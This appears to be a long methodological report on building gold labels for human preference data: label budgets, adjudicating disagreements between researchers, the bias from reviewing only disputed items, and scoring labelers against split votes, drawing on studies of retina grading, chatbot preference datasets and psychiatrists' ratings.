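Researchers with time to provide 300 labels could label 300 items once each or 100 items three times each. The table compares the two plans under the independent-error model, assuming each researcher is right 84% of the time (own arithmetic).

| | 300 items, one label each | 100 items, three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold labels | about 48 (16%) | about 7 (7%) |
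| Chance that the better of two AI judges scores higher | 97% | 91% |
| Standard error of researchers' agreement rate | can't be measured | about 3 points |

The second row assumes that one AI judge is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and that they err independently. The larger set is better for identifying the more accurate judge, even though more of its gold labels are wrong. Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is the best choice for this purpose if the budget is large enough, and a numerical search of nearly five billion cases suggests that the same is true for small budgets.

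Using three labels per item instead of one multiplies the expected gap between the judges' scores by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is a researcher's accuracy. That factor is 1.27 when p is 84%, and it never exceeds 1.5. Labeling three times as many items once each helps more, because it divides the gap's standard error by √3, or 1.73, while leaving the gap unchanged. An item with three labels is worth about 1.6 items with one label each (own arithmetic), but it requires three times as many labels as a single-label item.

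The theorem can fail if errors in the labels systematically favor the worse judge, or if the items themselves are expensive. Extra items are also a burden in a test for human applicants, because each applicant has to answer every item. A test of 100 items with three labels each is about as informative as one of 161 items with one label each. The longer test needs 139 fewer labels from the researchers, but 40 applicants would have to answer 2,440 more questions in total (own arithmetic). For a test that many people will take, three labels per item may therefore take less work overall.

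Three labels per item are also better if the team will use the items to correct trainees, since trainees may learn the wrong lesson from each wrong gold label. The team also needs repeated labels to measure how often the researchers agree. If the team instead wants to predict how a panel of annotators would vote on many items, the evidence favors collecting fewer labels per item and covering more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that, in three datasets of emotion labels, the first extra label on an item improved predictions more than twice as much as the second. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. This result may not carry over to other tasks.

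When the labels are used to train a model instead, the choice between repeating labels and labelling more examples can depend on the error rate. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) found in *Quantity vs Quality* that repeating labels became more valuable than adding new images as they added more errors to the labels of a standard image dataset. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 test with language models in which single labels on more examples did better at realistic error rates. In 2020, OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison so that it could label as many comparisons as possible, even though it knew that three would be more reliable.

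A team that wants both a broad test and a check on its researchers could split the 300 labels in half. Five researchers could label the same 30 items, which takes 150 labels and is about enough to tell independent errors from coin flips. Each could then use 30 of the remaining labels on items no one else labels. Dividing these single-label items among the researchers would make it harder for a labeler to pass by sharing one researcher's quirks.

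## Adjudicating disagreements between researchers

If two of three researchers prefer summary A of a post about a dog and the third prefers B, a majority vote makes A the gold label without revealing why they disagreed. One of them may have missed the post's mention of a landlord, for example. In adjudication, researchers first label independently, then settle disagreements through discussion or by asking another judge. A researcher in the minority can then prevail by giving a good reason, but also by being more forceful or senior.

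### From independent labels to a final one

Each researcher labels every comparison alone, as in an agreement study, but also writes a sentence or two explaining each choice. The team saves these answers before anyone sees a colleague's.

People aren't good at predicting when others will disagree with their labels, which makes it risky to save time by having one person label everything and flag the comparisons that colleagues would dispute. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, asked crowdworkers whether others would agree with their labels. The workers' predictions were 61% accurate on one task, where guessing would give 50%, and no better than guessing on the other.

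The team then decides which items to reopen. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a two-step scheme for *AlignSurvey*, a benchmark for language models that simulate survey respondents. Three graduate-level researchers independently labeled 644 interview passages as showing a positive, neutral or negative attitude. If at least two chose the same label, it became the provisional gold label. If all three differed, a senior expert read the transcript and the researchers' written reasons, then made the final decision. Pairs of researchers agreed on 79% to 85% of passages, so the expert can't have decided more than about 18% of them (own arithmetic).

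Three researchers choosing between only two responses always produce a majority, so this scheme would never send a comparison to the expert. A team comparing pairs of summaries should therefore reopen every 2–1 split, which would be about 40% of comparisons at the 2020 researchers' agreement rate.

The researchers read each other's reasons, discuss the disagreement, and then each privately choose A, B or "no single answer". Schaekermann and colleagues gave their workers a similar option, "irresolvable", so that people would change their labels only if they were persuaded. They also hid the final choices until everyone had chosen. If the researcher who picked B had noticed the inspection and still thinks the friendship matters more, "no single answer" may be the accurate label for the dog post. The team can then leave the post out of labelers' scores, but it should keep the original labels,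 the reasons and the name of whoever made the decision.

Some disputes reveal a fault in the task, so the team may need to change the guidelines as well as the label. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people who have discussed a disputed case together propose a guideline for similar future cases. For the dog post, the guideline might be "include a deadline if the writer has to act before it". Lin and colleagues traced their remaining disagreements mainly to specialist jargon and to sarcastic or ambivalent remarks, and suggested adding a glossary and more examples of sarcasm. After changing a rule, the team should recheck every gold label it affects, including those everyone agreed on.

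### What 95% agreement after discussion means

In OpenAI's 2020 project, researchers agreed on 73% of comparisons in the main sample and on about 95% of those they had discussed with each other. The higher figure doesn't necessarily show that discussion works very well, because Stiennon and colleagues don't report how many comparisons they discussed, how they chose them, or whether they recorded their labels before or after talking. If they recorded them afterward, high agreement would be expected.

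Suppose two researchers disagree on 27 of 100 comparisons, and discussion settles 22 of them, raising agreement to 95%. Under the independent-error model, each was right on about 84 comparisons beforehand, including half of the disputed ones. If the researcher with the correct label always persuades the other, each gains 11 correct labels and is now right on about 95. If the more stubborn researcher always prevails, and is no more likely to be right, each is still right on only about 84 (own arithmetic). Agreement is 95% whether discussion corrects oversights or produces conformity.

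After the discussion, the team can have the same researchers label fresh comparisons independently. They should agree more than 73% of the time if they have worked out a common standard for deadlines, but fall back to about 73% if they were just giving way to each other. The fresh comparisons must be as difficult as the old ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 73% to 83%, the team would need about 270 comparisons before the discussion and another 270 after it (own arithmetic).

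Agreement on fresh comparisons may also stay the same because the discussion corrected one-off oversights. A researcher who missed the landlord's inspection won't learn much from that mistake about the next post. To check for this, the team could give about 20 of the settled comparisons to a researcher who wasn't in the discussion and doesn't know the outcomes. She should agree with the outcomes about 84% of the time if the discussion found the better summary each time, and about half the time if they were arbitrary. Twenty comparisons would usually be enough to tell the difference (own arithmetic). She could still agree because she shares a mistaken preference with the rest of the team.

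### Adjudicated grades for eye disease

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared adjudication with majority voting on 1,813 photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists independently graded each photograph on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

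The consensus grade differed from the majority's on 113 photographs (6%). It was more severe on 97 and less severe on 16 (my calculation from the published counts). According to the consensus, 210 photographs showed at least moderate disease. The majority vote had missed 25 of these, or 11.9%, while the individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%.

The specialists revisited only photographs on which somebody had disagreed, so where they overturned the majority's grade, one specialist had presumably convinced the other two rather than giving in to them. The changes were also mostly toward more severe disease, as we would expect if one specialist had spotted a tiny lesion that the others had missed.

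But Krause and colleagues used the panel's own consensus to judge how much the panel had improved. One specialist's original grades were closer to the consensus than the others' (a weighted kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.82 and 0.80). This person may have been the best grader or the most persuasive, and we can't tell which from these figures. The panel also didn't reopen photographs that all three specialists had graded wrongly in the same way, so the majority may have missed more than 11.9%. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing different adjudication panels, which would help show how much the result depends on who is on the panel.

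Krause and colleagues provide one piece of evidence that doesn't depend only on the specialists agreeing with each other. They trained a model to grade the photographs, tested it at different image resolutions, and measured the chance that it would rank a photograph with at least mild disease above one without it. Higher resolution raised this chance from 95.2% to 98.4% when they scored the model against the consensus, but by only about 1% when they scored it against the majority vote. The consensus therefore seems to reflect fine details in the photographs that the majority vote missed. However, they had tuned the model on other grades that specialists had adjudicated in the same way, which may explain part of the difference.

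The specialists also changed the standard as they worked. The usual definitions didn't settle some cases, such as whether a photograph with numerous hemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease, so they agreed on more precise ones. They thought the result was more precise than everyday clinical practice. They also discovered that some of them had been judging macular edema, a related swelling, by deposits up to twice as far from the center of vision as the protocol allowed. They reassessed every photograph that might show the condition, not just the disputed ones.

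Adjudication should help when a researcher overlooks a sentence in a post, just as it should when a specialist overlooks a lesion. But adjudication will probably help less with near-tied comparisons, because two summaries may be about equally good, while a lesion is either there or not.

### Which disputes people can resolve

Discussion can greatly improve accuracy when a question has a right answer. In *Cicero* (2018), crowdworkers argued over several turns about a word-association task based on the game Codenames, and individual workers' accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

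Schaekermann and colleagues studied which disputes people could resolve. They recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks. One was to judge whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. The other was to judge, using a written definition, whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place. After the workers labeled independently, software put them into groups of three with one dissenter each. The groups discussed their disputes by text chat in two rounds, and a dispute counted as resolved only if everyone finally chose the same label.

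Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute if their members attributed it to personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. The odds of resolution were about 88% lower when everyone in a group blamed personal taste than when no one did. The same comparison gives odds about 77% lower for fuzzy definitions and for contradictory evidence (own arithmetic from the published regression). Workers named these causes after the discussion, so some may have blamed taste because they had failed to agree.

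Once Schaekermann and colleagues had accounted for the other factors, disputes about sarcasm, which might seem harder to settle, were slightly more likely to be resolved than disputes about the definition of "lived in", although the difference wasn't statistically significant. So the subjectivity of summary quality isn't enough reason to assume that a team's researchers can't settle disputes about summaries. The reasons they give in a particular dispute are probably a better guide to whether they can settle it.

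Groups were also more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than another. The member who wrote more may have explained something the others had missed, or may have worn them down. People who were persuaded early may also have had less to write. A team that judges its meetings by how many disputes they resolve could end up favoring meetings that one person dominates.

The workers also had a financial reason to agree. Schaekermann and colleagues offered a 50-cent bonus for each dispute on which the whole group chose the correct answer, so a single holdout would have cost everyone the bonus. Workers were under less pressure to settle on a label because "irresolvable" could count as correct, but they still had to agree with one another to earn the bonus.

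One study concludes that discussion can improve accuracy. To separate the effect of discussion from that of taking another look, the study had some workers reconsider their labels alone and others reconsider after seeing how the group had voted. One worker wrote, "After rereading, I realize the whole review is a joke". A labeling team could likewise ask researchers to look again at disputed comparisons before discussing them. If a researcher changes her label after rereading alone, without knowing how her colleagues voted, she can't be conforming to them.

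### The bias from reviewing only disputes

Teams also adjudicate between gold labels and labelers. After a labeler takes a test, the researchers review every item where she disagreed with the gold label, correct the gold labels that turn out to be wrong, and score her again. This makes her score too high, although it seems fair to her.

Adjudicating only the disagreements is a known problem in medical test evaluation, where it is called discrepant analysis or discrepancy analysis. Researchers compare a new test with an imperfect standard, then use a further test to settle only the cases on which the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that this method is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates.

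Suppose a labeler and the gold labels are each right on 84% of 1,000 comparisons, their errors are independent, and the researchers settle every dispute correctly.

| Who was right at first | Comparisons | How the labeler's answers count after review |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 706 | Right |
| Labeler only | 134 | Right |
| Gold label only | 134 | Wrong |
| Neither | 26 | Right |

The labeler now scores 86.6%, although she is right only 84% of the time. The extra 2.6 points come from the 26 comparisons that she and the gold labels both got wrong. Because each comparison has only two options, their wrong answers match, so the researchers never review these comparisons.

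The review still reduced the errors in the gold labels from 160 to 26, but this labeler also made all 26 of the remaining errors. A second labeler who is equally accurate but makes independent errors would score about 82.3% (own arithmetic) against the revised gold labels, about 4 points below the first labeler.

The overestimate always equals the share of comparisons that the labeler and the gold labels both get wrong, so it tends to be larger for weaker labelers and for those who share the researchers' errors. A labeler who is right 84% of the time scores 92% after the review if half of her mistakes are also in the gold labels. A labeler who is right 90% of the time but errs independently of the gold labels scores slightly lower, at 91.6% (own arithmetic).

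*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found a similar pattern in simulations of two medical tests scored against an imperfect standard. Estimates of the differences between the tests' error rates could have fairly little bias. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the standard's and the other test's were not.

Evaluations of AI systems can have this problem too. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with the people who grade photographs for a national screening program. For photographs that nobody had adjudicated, the study treated the severity grade as correct if the algorithm and the human grader agreed on it. Any mistake they shared would therefore count as a success for both. This inflates both scores by the same amount, so it should distort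 the comparison between them less than it distorts either score.

A team should check a random sample of unchallenged gold labels anyway, and doing so also lets it correct this bias. In the example, the labeler agrees with the gold labels on about 730 comparisons. If the team reviews 100 of these, it should find three or four on which both were wrong, which suggests about 26 in total. Subtracting 26 from 866 gives 840, the correct figure. The estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points (own arithmetic), much of which the team could remove by reviewing more of the agreed comparisons. If the gold labels shared half of the labeler's errors, the team should find nine or ten in the sample. The team should mix agreed and disputed comparisons so that the reviewers can't tell which are which.

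If there isn't time for this, the team can publish the original score and report the review separately. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* did this for a test that looks for infections in joint fluid. Its investigators retested samples with disputed results and reported the findings, but didn't use them to recalculate the test's performance. Calling the labeler's score "agreement" rather than "accuracy" would also help. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends similar wording for medical tests when there is no true gold standard.

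### Who should decide

A senior researcher's decision adds nothing when she is one of the two people in the dispute, even if she is the obvious person to settle it. If she always wins her disputes with a junior colleague, the gold labels are the ones she would have produced alone, because her choice becomes the label whether or not they agree. The team has then collected the junior researcher's labels without using them.

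A third person who hasn't seen either label can do better. If she labels only the comparisons the first two disagree on, the result is the same as a majority vote of three. At the 2020 researchers' agreement rate, that is 27% of the comparisons (own arithmetic).

Calling in a senior expert to overrule 2–1 votes is harder to justify. Under the independent-error model, the majority is already right on 84% of these comparisons, so an expert who is also right 84% of the time would make the gold labels no more accurate. To improve them, she has to be more accurate than her colleagues on these comparisons. Reading their reasons or having expertise in the subject of the post might make her more accurate, but a team shouldn't assume that a senior title does. It can test her on comparisons where it already knows which summary readers understand better.

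The judge should also be independent of both sides. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* looked at four studies that had used DNA-based retests to settle disputes between a DNA-based test and older methods. The retests were expected to favor the DNA-based test because they worked in much the same way. They generally did when only that test had found a pathogen, but when only the older methods had found one, the retests more often favored the older methods, so a shared method didn't always decide the outcome. A researcher who wrote the guidelines with one of the people in a dispute may have a similar conflict. The team can reduce the risk by removing names from the labels and reasons before she reads them.

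Anonymity can help in group discussions too. Schaekermann and colleagues gave each worker a pseudonym and used written chat, partly to avoid bias from tone of voice. In a team of five who know each other's opinions well, pseudonyms may do little to hide who is writing, but the junior researchers could at least give their reasons before the senior ones.

Researchers' confidence after settling a disagreement is a poor test of whether they chose the right label. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research which found that jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more and were more confident in the result. Researchers who must agree on every gold label may also become more confident, whether or not their labels have improved.

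Seniority matters more when a gold label is a stipulation. The person responsible for the product can decide that summaries should include deadlines, and should write the rule down so that labelers can apply it to other posts. If researchers disagree about which summary tells readers more about the woman's situation, seniority gives no special knowledge of the answer.

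## Using disagreement as information about the task

Some disagreements remain after a second reading and a discussion. The team then has no gold label for the comparison, but it may have found a fault in the prompt or the guidelines, or a question that competent people will keep disagreeing about. The right next step depends on the cause.

Suppose one researcher picks summary A of the dog post and another picks B. There are at least five possible causes.

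| Cause | In the dog post | Evidence for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | One researcher overlooked the inspection | Rereading alone, she changes her answer and can say what she missed | Correct the label |
| A near tie | The summaries are about equally good | Both researchers waver when they repeat the comparison | Record a tie and leave the item out of tests |
| An unclear prompt | The post could be asking about the landlord or about the friendship | Their written reasons describe different requests | Clarify or drop the prompt |
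| Unranked criteria | A has more of the purpose, B more of the essence | They agree on each summary's merits but weigh them differently | Rank the criteria, or ask about each one separately |
| A lasting difference in values or professional approach | One thinks a summary should convey feelings | The difference persists through repeats, discussion and clearer guidelines | Set a rule, or record both views |

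### Relabeling and written reasons

Relabeling helps separate slips and near ties from the other causes. After a few weeks, both researchers label the disputed comparisons again, alone and without seeing their earlier answers. On each comparison, they may agree, both keep their original choices, or both switch and still disagree. If the disputes were only noise, both would keep their choices about as often as both would switch.

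Suppose two researchers each label the same comparison twice, and let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second researcher pick A. The chance that they disagree at first and both keep their choices is (a − b)² higher than the chance that they disagree at first and both switch (own arithmetic). This difference is zero only if the two researchers are equally likely to pick A. Suppose that, of 100 comparisons they first disagreed on, they now agree on 45, both keep their choices on 45, and both switch on 10. About 35 of the disagreements (45 − 10) then reflect a stable difference between them. This estimate will be too high if they remember their first answers, and a little too high if one of them is more careless than the other.

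A stable difference in labels may come from a misreading rather than a difference in values, since a researcher who always misreads the same rule will also label consistently. Her written reasons may reveal the misreading, but people can find a reason for almost any choice, including a guess.

Peng and colleagues asked their designers to explain earlier choices on 106 pairs of screens that had split the group almost evenly. Thirteen designers wrote 1,378 explanations. Designers on opposite sides often mentioned the same concerns but weighed them differently. For example, some wanted calm screens with few options, while others wanted more information in one view. This looks like a case of unranked criteria. However, GPT-5 summarized the explanations and was prompted to describe the main trade-off in each pair, so it would probably have reported one even if some designers had been guessing.

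Their modeling results are better evidence. Models trained on one designer's choices predicted her other choices better than models trained on the whole group's, although the group's data was 20 times larger. If the designers had differed only through mistakes and random choices, the models trained on the larger dataset should have predicted better.

### What annotators disagreed about in two datasets

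In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement between annotators in two datasets of chatbot responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

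They developed ten categories for the causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. A pair can fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
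| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the database in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. Both readings of the prompt are reasonable, so labelers would learn from a gold label only which reading a researcher happened to have. A team could add a clarifying sentence to the prompt, or make a rule that the chatbot should ask what the user means.

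Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues treat disputes about style as differences in individual taste, which may be right for a survey of users. But a developer that wants short responses can say so in the guidelines, and many of these disputes would then have a correct answer. The mix of causes also differs a good deal between datasets. Disputes between two ways of refusing made up a fifth of the total in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2, so a team needs to sort its own disputes rather than rely on these percentages.

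The table has no category for annotators' slips, such as clicking the wrong button or misreading the instructions, so it doesn't show how many disputes they caused. Its "errors" are faults in the responses, such as a false statement that one annotator noticed and another missed or thought unimportant. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) nevertheless cites the study for the claim that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disputes.

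Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disputes came from people's preferences rather than their mistakes. That is plausible, but almost any two chatbot responses differ in length or format, so an observer could blame length for a dispute that a misclick caused. Three of the researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes when they classified 50 new disputes from each dataset (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Having the original annotators relabel even a few dozen of the disputed pairs would have tested the conclusion more directly.

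### Rating criteria separately

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. One response answers fully, and the other refuses and warns of the legal consequences. Two labelers may agree that the first is more helpful and the second less harmful, yet disagree about which is better because nobody has told them which criterion matters more.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) use this example to explain why they had crowdworkers judge the two criteria separately. The workers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers collected a single overall preference on responses from the first round of the project. Workers agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of harmlessness judgments, compared with 61.65% of overall preferences.

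Separating the criteria therefore reduced disagreement from 38% to between 31% and 33%, a fall of between an eighth and a fifth (own arithmetic). That is a useful gain from changing the questions. But most of the disagreement remained, so unranked criteria can't have been the only cause, and perhaps weren't the main one. Dai and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates.

The researchers' approval of the workers' labels changed more, from at least 90% with separate criteria to below 80% with one overall preference. The 90% partly reflects the project's rules. To be hired, a worker had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answer key, which about 70 of 200 candidates did. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% or more of the labels they checked. The drop to below 80% is more informative, assuming the overall preferences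 came from workers who had passed the same screening.

Workers found it hard at first to rate helpfulness without considering harm, so the team wrote guides with examples. Separate ratings also don't settle which response to the would-be serial killer is better. Dai and colleagues trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, then trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average predicted harm below a limit. The researchers weighed the two criteria once, when they set the limit, instead of leaving each crowdworker to weigh them in his or her own way. They could change the limit later without collecting new labels.

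A team could try the same with the dog post by asking the researchers which summary better captures the post's essence and which better captures its purpose. If the researchers agree on both answers but disagree on the overall winner, the guidelines need to rank the two criteria. If they disagree about the essence, ranking essence above purpose won't settle the dispute.

### Three psychiatrists with three standards

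Professional training can produce lasting differences too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as self-harm, delusions and addiction. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the responses. After a 90-minute session to practice and discuss the rating scales, the psychiatrists separately scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm. They did not know which model had written each response.

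The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between responses rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 for how clearly a chatbot conveys its limits ("boundaries") to 0.295 for active listening. The researchers follow a convention that treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Raters disagreed more on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts than on those about ADHD.

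The psychiatrists consistently differed in the same direction, so slips can't explain their disagreement. On boundaries, Expert A's average score was 3.82 and Expert C's was 2.13. Expert C gave 92% of the responses a 2. In interviews afterwards, Expert C said they gave high scores only to chatbots that explicitly reminded users that they were AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

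In the interviews, the experts also differed more broadly in what they prioritized. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, so a safe but cold answer could count as a failure. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which the chatbot usually can't know. Jafari and colleagues conclude that each psychiatrist had a coherent clinical framework, and that more discussion would either leave the disagreement unresolved or make someone give up a defensible position.

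Not all of the numbers fit this account. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was −0.203 for boundaries, which the researchers take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, others scored low. Expert C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that Expert A gave a 4, but Expert C also gave a 2 to 92% of all responses. The two seem to have had different thresholds rather than opposite preferences. The researchers also say that Expert C saw the most potential harm, but Expert C gave the highest scores, and a 5 on their published scale means no foreseeable harm.

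Part of the dispute about boundaries may come from a fault in the rating scale. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A response that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. A rule on whether a referral is enough might bring the scores much closer together without changing anyone's view of good psychiatry. We'd need to test such a rule before agreeing with Jafari and colleagues that this disagreement is irreducible.

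Averaging the scores would not be a good substitute for that rule. If Experts A and B each give a response 4 and Expert C gives it 2, the average is 3.3. On the scale, a 3 describes a chatbot that partly disclaims expertise but is still a little too directive. Two of the experts think the chatbot made its role clear enough and the third thinks it didn't, so a 3 describes none of their views. A labeler who learned from the 3.3 would not know whether to reward explicit disclaimers. Because Expert C gave nearly everything a 2, that psychiatrist's scores would also rarely affect which of two responses had the higher average.

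Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their framework before they start, then recording it with each rating. The developer of a crisis hotline could give more weight to the experts whose approach suits callers in danger. The developer of a general chatbot has a harder problem because they can't be sure who is writing to it. The researchers propose more cautious behavior or human review on the topics experts disagree about most.

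Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is. They also rated each response only once, so we can't tell how much of their remaining disagreement came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently.

### Answers with no settled preference behind them

A person may also answer without having any preference. Survey research from the 1960s found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on this finding to argue that something similar happens when annotators judge chatbots, especially on questions of value.

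They distinguish four kinds of response. An annotator may have a genuine preference, have no preference and answer anyway, construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, or misunderstand the task. Repeating an item helps detect missing preferences, and rewording it helps detect constructed ones. Changing the order of the responses can reveal annotators who pick the first acceptable answer.

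In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100, one annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% of these cases reflected no preference and 32% reflected a constructed one. These percentages apply only to inconsistent scores, not to all ratings in the dataset.

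Annotators also rated some prompts differently when they were reworded. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. For pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

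Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness as an explanation for the inconsistencies, which persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and depended on the wording and type of content. They also found that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, because consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher. This last result is difficult to interpret because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may have favored severe annotators as well as thoughtful ones.

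The argument applies less to a researcher comparing two short summaries under guidelines than to a member of the public scoring a chatbot's politics. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse responses reflect stable preferences, and that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. Still, a team should run the test before it treats disagreement among its researchers as a difference in values. It could change the dog to a cat, reword both summaries slightly, and see whether each researcher makes the same choice. If one of them switches from A to B after these changes, her original vote for A is poor evidence of a view about deadlines.

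Such tests cannot detect whether researchers interpret the criteria in the same way. Two researchers may each be perfectly consistent while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting, and this difference would be apparent only from their reasons.

### Scoring a labeler against a split vote

If a team keeps disputed items in its test, it needs a fair way to score them. Suppose three of five researchers chose A and two chose B. The usual method marks a labeler wrong for choosing B, although a majority of five other researchers could easily have chosen B.

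The team can instead ask the labeler for the probability, p, that a researcher picked at random from the panel chose A. The Brier score is the squared difference between this forecast and what the researcher did, counting A as 1 and B as 0. Averaged over the five votes, it is

0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p² = (p − 0.6)² + 0.24

Lower scores are better, and the best forecast is 60%. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the labeler gave to the researcher's actual choice, averaged in the same way. It is also lowest at 60%. The table compares four labelers, using scores calculated for this report.

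| Forecast for A | Majority marking, 3–2 vote | Brier score, 3–2 vote | Log score, 3–2 vote | Brier score, 5–0 vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Right | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 60% | Right | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 40% | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 10% | Wrong | 0.49 | 1.42 | 0.81 |

The labeler who says 40% would presumably choose B, so majority marking counts her as wrong. But on the 3–2 item she does better by both scores than the labeler who was 90% sure of A, because she recognized that the comparison was close. If all five researchers had chosen A, the confident labeler would do much better. To score well, a labeler therefore has to know which comparisons are clear, as well as which summary most researchers chose.

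The Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, which discourages labelers from overstating their confidence. If the team instead gave credit equal to the probability placed on each researcher's choice, a labeler who believed that 60% chose A would do best by claiming to be certain. The log score gives an infinite penalty if she says 100% and even one researcher disagrees, so the team can cap forecasts at 99% or use the Brier score.

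The vote share from a 3–2 split has a standard error of about 22 percentage points (my calculation). These errors tend to cancel out over a long test, so the scores are more useful for comparing labelers than for judging one answer.

Forecasting the researchers' choices is a different skill from judging summaries, and the crowdworkers in Schaekermann and colleagues' study weren't good at predicting disagreement. Asking for the labeler's own choice as well would be sensible. She can then prefer B, explain why, and still score well by predicting that most of the researchers prefer A.

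### Whether to keep the whole distribution

Forecasts like these need a record of how the researchers voted, and some authors argue that this record should replace the single gold label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) credits Aroyo and Welty with challenging early on, in 2015, the idea that crowdsourced labels have one true answer. Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for legitimate disagreement, as opposed to errors such as misclicks. Older methods, like Dawid and Skene's, treat disagreement as noise around a hidden correct answer. Many newer ones predict each annotator's answer or the distribution of answers.

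Keeping the distribution of votes lets a team choose later how to combine them and also protects minority standards. If the same researcher is outvoted every time, majority labels remove her standard from the data, however well she can defend it.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, is one way a developer could use the extra information. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, the method predicts individual annotators' votes from the content, the annotator and demographic information. A developer can then specify a jury and see how it would probably vote. With enough data from psychiatrists, the developer could predict how a jury of people like Expert C would judge a response with no disclaimer. Demographic categories are a crude way to choose jurors, though. Xu and Jurgens report that these categories don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks,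 and warn against assuming that individuals will answer as their group does.

One objection is that a model must still produce a single output, so a reader of the dog post sees one summary even if the researchers were split. Xu and colleagues answer with an analogy to courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority but publish the dissenting opinions. A dissent stored in the developer's files doesn't help the reader much, but it lets the developer find every close decision if it later changes its mind about deadlines. A jury doesn't remove the need to choose between views, since someone has to pick the jurors, but the developer can at least state whom it picked.

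Carelessness is a more serious problem for this approach, because a distribution of votes records slips as well as differences in values. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks. If slips are independent, five researchers who are each right 84% of the time will be unanimous on only 42% of comparisons (own arithmetic), and a team that treated every vote as a considered judgment would often see a minority view where none exists. Xu and colleagues agree that it's hard in practice to separate errors from legitimate variation. Relabeling disputed items is probably the best remedy, and the team should do it before drawing conclusions from a lone dissent.

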